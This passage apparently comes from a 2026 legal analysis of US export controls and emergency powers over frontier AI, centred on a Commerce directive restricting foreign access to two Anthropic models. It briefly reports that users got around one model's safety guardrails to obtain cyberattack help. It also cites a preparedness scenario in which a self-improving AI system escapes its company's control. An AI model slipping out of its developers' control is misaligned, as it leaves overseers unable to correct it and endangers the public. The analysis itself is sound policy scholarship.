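Commerce's licensing regulations under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) cover shipments abroad, and can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). The regulations generally do not cover software that is already public, so they give Commerce little control over a model whose weights anyone can download. Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

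On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter about its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to them in any country. US citizens and permanent residents were still allowed to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

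The letter cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice because the letter applied to people from every foreign country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for applying the regulation worldwide.

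*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days later, describes the two sides' very different accounts. According to David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, a company trusted by both sides (reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic) had shown that users could get around Fable's safety guardrails and obtain help with cyberattacks. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic said the tester had found a narrow gap that exposed a few minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known about these vulnerabilities before Fable's release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

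The public evidence does not show which account is right. If Anthropic was correct about the other models, restricting only its own would have done little for security, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict the others. Hegseth also celebrated the directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company, which made it easier to see the directive as part of the earlier quarrel. On the other hand, Commerce quickly relaxed its position. It let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 on 26 June and revoked the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert.

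### Whether access to a model is an export

The directive's legality depends largely on whether a company exports a model when it lets a foreigner use it. A person who types a question into Fable receives an answer, but the model stays on servers Anthropic controls, and the user never sees its weights or code.

Commerce's own record weighs against the claim that it can already apply export controls to remote access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it said that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a "release", the act that makes a deemed export. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if Commerce already had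 that power.

Commerce could reply that AI differs from ordinary software because of distillation, which means using a model's answers to huge numbers of questions to train a competing model. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review essay points out that programmers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and Commerce's rules still do not treat showing the finished program to a foreigner as a deemed export. If a small number of people copy a model through millions of questions, that might justify limits on unusually heavy use, but it is a poor reason to cut off every foreign customer.

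Rozenshtein suggests another theory. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, so a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This would fit the government's stated fear better, but the letter named the models rather than particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. The theory would justify a ban on all access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

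The model weights are the easiest part of the system to regulate as technology. In January 2025 Biden's Commerce Department put the weights of some advanced models under export control, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Controls on weights alone would have applied to foreign employees who work with the weights directly, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the problem. Ordinary users of Fable would not have been affected, because they never receive the weights.

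On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had been using Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC. It asked the court to strike down the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the statute and that the model counts as informational material. Congress has exempted most decisions under ECRA from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a claim that Commerce lacked the power is more promising than a claim that it used the power unreasonably. The revocation a week later left little for a judge to block and may have made the case moot.

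### Voluntary review after the directive

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* that review is now voluntary "in name only", because every developer knows that refusing could bring a letter like the one Anthropic received. It accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president deciding alone and in secret which models the public may use.

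OpenAI's behaviour fits this argument but does not prove it, because the company had endorsed the June order and said it would press for mandatory evaluations, so it had its own reasons to cooperate. What the government now asks of developers is also hard to judge, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to publish it, and the NSA's tests are classified. A company that objected to a decision might therefore not know what standard its model had failed to meet.

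## Proposals to declare an emergency over AI

By early December 2026, no president had declared a national emergency over AI itself, although people had been proposing one for more than three years. Some proposals rely on powers the president already has, while others would have Congress grant new ones.

### Who has proposed what

In March 2023 Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and other technology figures signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause development. Later that year *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution*, an essay in The New Republic, replied that the profit motive would keep companies from stopping and that the president should step in. It called for an emergency declaration, "if only to determine when" national security required a pause. The president would put government-paid, non-voting directors on the boards of companies such as OpenAI and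 DeepMind. They could read every internal document on AI development and would write reports on the risks, which the president would send to Congress. The arrangement would end after a year unless the directors' findings justified renewing it.

The declaration would do little in this plan. A president has to name the statutes that an emergency will activate, and the essay cites none that lets a president appoint company directors. The essay relies mainly on the president's war powers under the Constitution. If the aim is to see documents, section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) is a better basis and needs no declaration.

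The Center for American Progress and a legal policy group, Governing for Impact, made a more cautious proposal in 2024. *The White House*, a chapter of their joint report, recommends that the National Security Council prepare a memorandum on possible AI emergencies, the criteria for acting and the powers available. The chapter's examples of emergencies include a stock market crash that begins when many trading algorithms sell the same asset at once, and AI that makes biological weapons easier to develop. The report suggests using IEEPA to freeze foreign assets linked to a crisis or to sanction foreigners who steal AI source code. It also raises the more ambitious question of whether IEEPA could reach an American company's model because the model was trained on foreign-made chips.

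The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted Congress to create emergency powers specifically for AI. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) lists them alongside development permits, hardware monitoring and changes to civil liability. After a critic said the powers could last six months, the group's executive director, Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months unless the president approved.

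Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech on 2 December 2026 and asked Congress to act. His speech did not change the law, because only the president can formally declare an emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders wants to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar. It would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. The bill has not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. He conceded that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

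Sanders's route is slower but legally much safer. Congress can regulate American companies' training runs under its power over interstate commerce, whether or not a foreigner is involved. A president acting alone would need an existing law that grants that power.

### A ban on large training runs

A president who declared an emergency over AI might try to use IEEPA to forbid American companies from starting any training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's Executive Order 14110. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that a government that feared dangerous models would want to stop them before they are trained, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide. Once the model exists, a few chips are enough to run it, and nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy.

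The president would also have to keep lowering the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a company could match a 10²⁶-operation model one year later with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

IEEPA requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and a model that an American company trains in an American data centre looks like a domestic danger. The president could cite foreign hackers who might steal or misuse the model. The Center for American Progress report suggests citing the foreign chips instead, but that confuses the origin of a product's parts with the origin of the danger. By the same reasoning, a defective American car with an imported engine would be a foreign threat. Even a weak finding might survive in court, though, because judges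 seldom question a president's judgment that a threat exists.

The foreign-interest requirement would be harder to get around. If a company owns its chips, the foreign manufacturer no longer has an interest in them. The president could look for other foreign interests, such as a shareholder, a lender with a claim on the data centre or a customer who has paid in advance for the finished model. The Center for American Progress report cites scholars who think the world economy is so interconnected that IEEPA could reach many domestic companies in a severe enough emergency. But a ban based on such interests would depend on how a company was financed, not on how dangerous its model was. A company might escape the ban by buying out its foreign investors and then train the same model.

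Massey (2025), in *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, finds a similar gap in investment law, which does not cover domestic AI projects with no foreign party. Massey, a Marine Corps lawyer, wants Congress to create an AI agency to regulate foundation models directly. Under IEEPA, the president could more safely block imports of chips and foreign money for large training runs. That would slow future projects, but companies could still use the chips they already own.

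The informational-materials exemption would matter less, because it protects the import and export of information, and a training run inside one data centre is neither. The exemption could become relevant if the government based its case on imported training data or on plans to send the finished model abroad.

The ban would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine, since it would stop the central work of some of the country's most valuable companies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the doctrine would require Congress to pass a new law before an agency could make developers seek approval for their models, though it says emergency powers might be enough in "a true emergency". Only three justices relied on the doctrine in the tariff case. But the order would also be hard to defend on an ordinary reading of IEEPA, because Congress wrote the act to control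 dealings with foreigners.

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) rejects using IEEPA even for a milder measure, compulsory government testing of American models before release. It argues briefly that this would require a stretched interpretation that courts would probably not accept. The foreign-interest requirement supports that view, because there may be no foreign party to the transaction when a company releases a model to American users. The paper prefers voluntary testing two or three weeks before release. If the tests showed that a serious cyberattack was likely and imminent, the federal cybersecurity agency could use a separate emergency fund to help possible victims strengthen their defences, without issuing any order to the developer.

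### Youngstown and the president's own powers

If IEEPA did not authorise the training ban, a president might claim the power directly from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president commander in chief. The main precedent against this is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Truman had seized steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court held that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

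Courts now usually follow Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. The government would say that Congress has been silent about AI training. A company would answer that Congress deliberately limited IEEPA to foreign interests, so using emergency power on purely domestic work would defy that limit.

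The New Republic essay argues that its plan differs from Truman's seizure of the steel mills because the steel companies were not developing "a potential threat to the existence of the state", and because the plan's directors would gather intelligence while leaving the AI companies in private hands. The point about ownership is somewhat persuasive. The argument about danger is weaker, because Truman also believed the country's safety depended on steel, which the army in Korea needed for its weapons. The Court's objection, that he had taken over Congress's job of making law, does not depend on what a company produces.

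The essay adds that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling, as Abraham Lincoln defied Chief Justice Roger Taney in 1861 over the suspension of habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention in court. Congress authorised the suspension two years later, but a plan that depends on defying the courts no longer rests on an argument about what the Constitution permits.

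The Center for American Progress report makes the narrower claim that a president may sometimes act without Congress to prevent imminent loss of life or damage to property. That authority might justify disconnecting an AI system that was attacking the power grid, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent rule about every company's future training runs.

### The First Amendment

A limit on computing power is easier to defend under the First Amendment than a limit on publishing research. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They rely partly on a 1990s case about export licences for encryption software. The judges in that case treated source code that researchers share as speech, but did not extend this to object code, the version that instructs a machine. The decision is not binding today. The Institute for Law & AI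 also thinks the case for restricting weights is stronger than for other software, because people cannot read weights, but it stresses that the law is unsettled.

The training ban would not stop anyone from publishing an idea, and it would apply to a model regardless of its output. But Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict research that makes training more efficient if they wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. Mark and Scher think a system for keeping such research secret would be a classic "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that these bans are unconstitutional, and the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The research restrictions would therefore be much harder to defend than the training ban itself.

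### A ban on serving foreign customers

IEEPA better fits an order that stops American companies from selling access to their models abroad. The customer is foreign, so the transaction plainly involves a foreign interest. If the government feared that foreign hackers would use the models, the threat would also come from abroad. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a president could go further and use IEEPA to build a partial licensing system. American developers would have to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions overseas, and foreign developers would have to follow safety rules before selling in the United States.

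The Institute says this depends on how courts interpret the informational-materials exemption. It is unclear whether the exemption covers model weights sent overseas or a model's answers. Harvard Law Review judged IEEPA an "even shakier" basis for the June directive restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models than the export-control law that Commerce used. Its first reason was the exemption. Its second was that the 2019 emergency over foreign technology in American networks, the most likely existing basis, was meant for imports, not exports. Its third was that the Treasury office that runs sanctions has no direct equivalent of an "is informed" letter.

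A president could largely fix the second and third problems with a new declaration about foreign use of American models and an order naming the companies it covered. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services, a useful precedent. But only Congress can change the exemption. The government's best argument might be that Treasury regulations protect only information that already exists, while a chatbot composes its answer after the customer asks. Congress's exemption does not include the word "existing", however, and a court could decide that the Treasury had read the law too narrowly.

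Such an order would not stop a company from training a dangerous model or selling it to Americans. It might still affect Americans, as the June directive did, if companies could not quickly identify their foreign users. To avoid that, a president could give companies time to check customers' identities, or limit the order to business accounts and a few countries.

### Section 606(c)

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 has no foreign-interest requirement, which makes it an attractive legal basis for a domestic shutdown. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war or a national emergency, the president may suspend or change the rules for any device "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations". The Center for American Progress report notes that this wording covers an enormous number of everyday devices, including smartphones. The president may also shut down radio stations and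 certain devices or put them under government control. The Institute for Law & AI says a broad reading might cover most of the computers and data centres used to train and run AI.

But the power to close a device is much narrower than the power to change the rules for it. The device must emit radiation between 10 kilohertz and 100 gigahertz and be "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles", like a radio beacon that an enemy aircraft could steer by. A server may emit some radiation at those frequencies, but nobody could navigate by it from five miles away. The condition concerns the device's signal, although the government might argue that a server also meets it by running an AI system that can help someone plan a route.

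The Institute says that using the section against AI would be unprecedented and considers it unlikely. Ball and Frazier dismiss the Communications Act along with IEEPA. A judge who doubted that Congress had granted a power to tax through the word "regulate" would probably also doubt that it had granted control of the AI industry in a law about radio.

### The energy emergency and the risk of abuse

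AI has already helped to justify one emergency declaration, though it was intended to expand AI rather than restrict it. Trump declared a national energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025) attributes the declaration to AI's demand for electricity, which the grid could not meet. Federal agencies have since used the declaration to keep coal plants from retiring and to shorten environmental reviews of energy and mining projects. It also let the president waive limits on a DPA power to direct investment in American industry, because the waiver requires only that a national emergency exist.

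Diamond considers this emergency a pretext, because the administration was blocking wind power while saying the country had too little energy. He links the cancellation of at least 26.5 gigawatts of new wind capacity in 2025, enough to power almost 10 million homes, to Trump's hostility to renewable energy. Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without further explanation. A government worried mainly about an electricity shortage would have had little reason to turn away new supply, although the growth of data centres does make a shortage plausible.

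Diamond also counts how often presidents issue emergency orders outside IEEPA. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many as any other recent president had in four or eight years. He was on course for six and a half times the average for a presidential term this century. The count includes only executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies". As Diamond says, this misses actions by agencies. It could also include some orders that mention an emergency but use little power. Even so, the increase is so large that wording alone probably doesn't explain it.

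An AI emergency would carry a particular risk of favouritism, because only a few companies build frontier models and IEEPA lets a president prohibit a type of transaction and then license exceptions. The president could therefore decide which of those companies kept their foreign customers or investors. Companies might worry about this because of the administration's treatment of Anthropic, which one court found to be unlawful retaliation, although another court rejected that claim. If the evidence about a model's dangers were classified, outsiders would struggle to tell a real security decision from a political one.

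In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that AI might also make emergencies last longer. He imagines a foreign government using AI to attack American power, water and financial systems. Within hours, the president invokes IEEPA, the DPA and Article II, and AI systems begin to monitor network traffic and screen payments. The attack is over in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. In Rozenshtein's view, emergencies used to be limited because wars and crises ended, whereas AI lets foreign enemies threaten the country all the time. He adds that presidents can act before Congress responds, keep the evidence secret and count on judges to defer. The president's own AI systems might eventually help decide what counts as an emergency.

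Rozenshtein overstates how temporary emergencies used to be. He notes himself that more than 40 were in effect when he spoke, the oldest dating from 1979. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling four months later also showed that judges will not always defer. But the tariffs were public, and importers could calculate what they had paid. A company or citizen would find it much harder to challenge a secret monitoring system.

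### When there is no time for legislation

The best argument for emergency power is that an AI crisis could require the government to act before Congress could write and pass a law. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company uses an AI system to speed up its own research tenfold. Within days or months, the system is far more capable than the best human scientists, and the company can no longer control it. The paper says that within 48 hours of seeing the warning signs, the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts.

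Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that the scenario is speculative, but an unlikely scenario can still be worth preparing for. It is a stronger argument for a power to stop one dangerous project for a short time than for an indefinite ban on a whole class of training runs. A declaration would be useless if officials did not know about the project. The paper's first three recommendations are about learning of such projects early, through regular interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline staffed by AI security experts and government auditors inside the companies.

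Congress could also authorise a rapid response before a crisis begins. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a regulator set safety standards for frontier developers. The government could go beyond those standards only if they had not kept pace with an imminent threat, and a court would promptly review its actions. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican representative Jay Obernolte wrote in 2026, also contains an emergency authority, along with independent audits and incident reporting, according to the online commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

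Such a law could cover a purely domestic training run and let officials act on the first day. It could also set a short time limit, like the two months in the Center for AI Policy's bill, so that a mistaken or dishonest order would not last for years. But prompt court review would add little protection if the government could withhold its test results from the judge.
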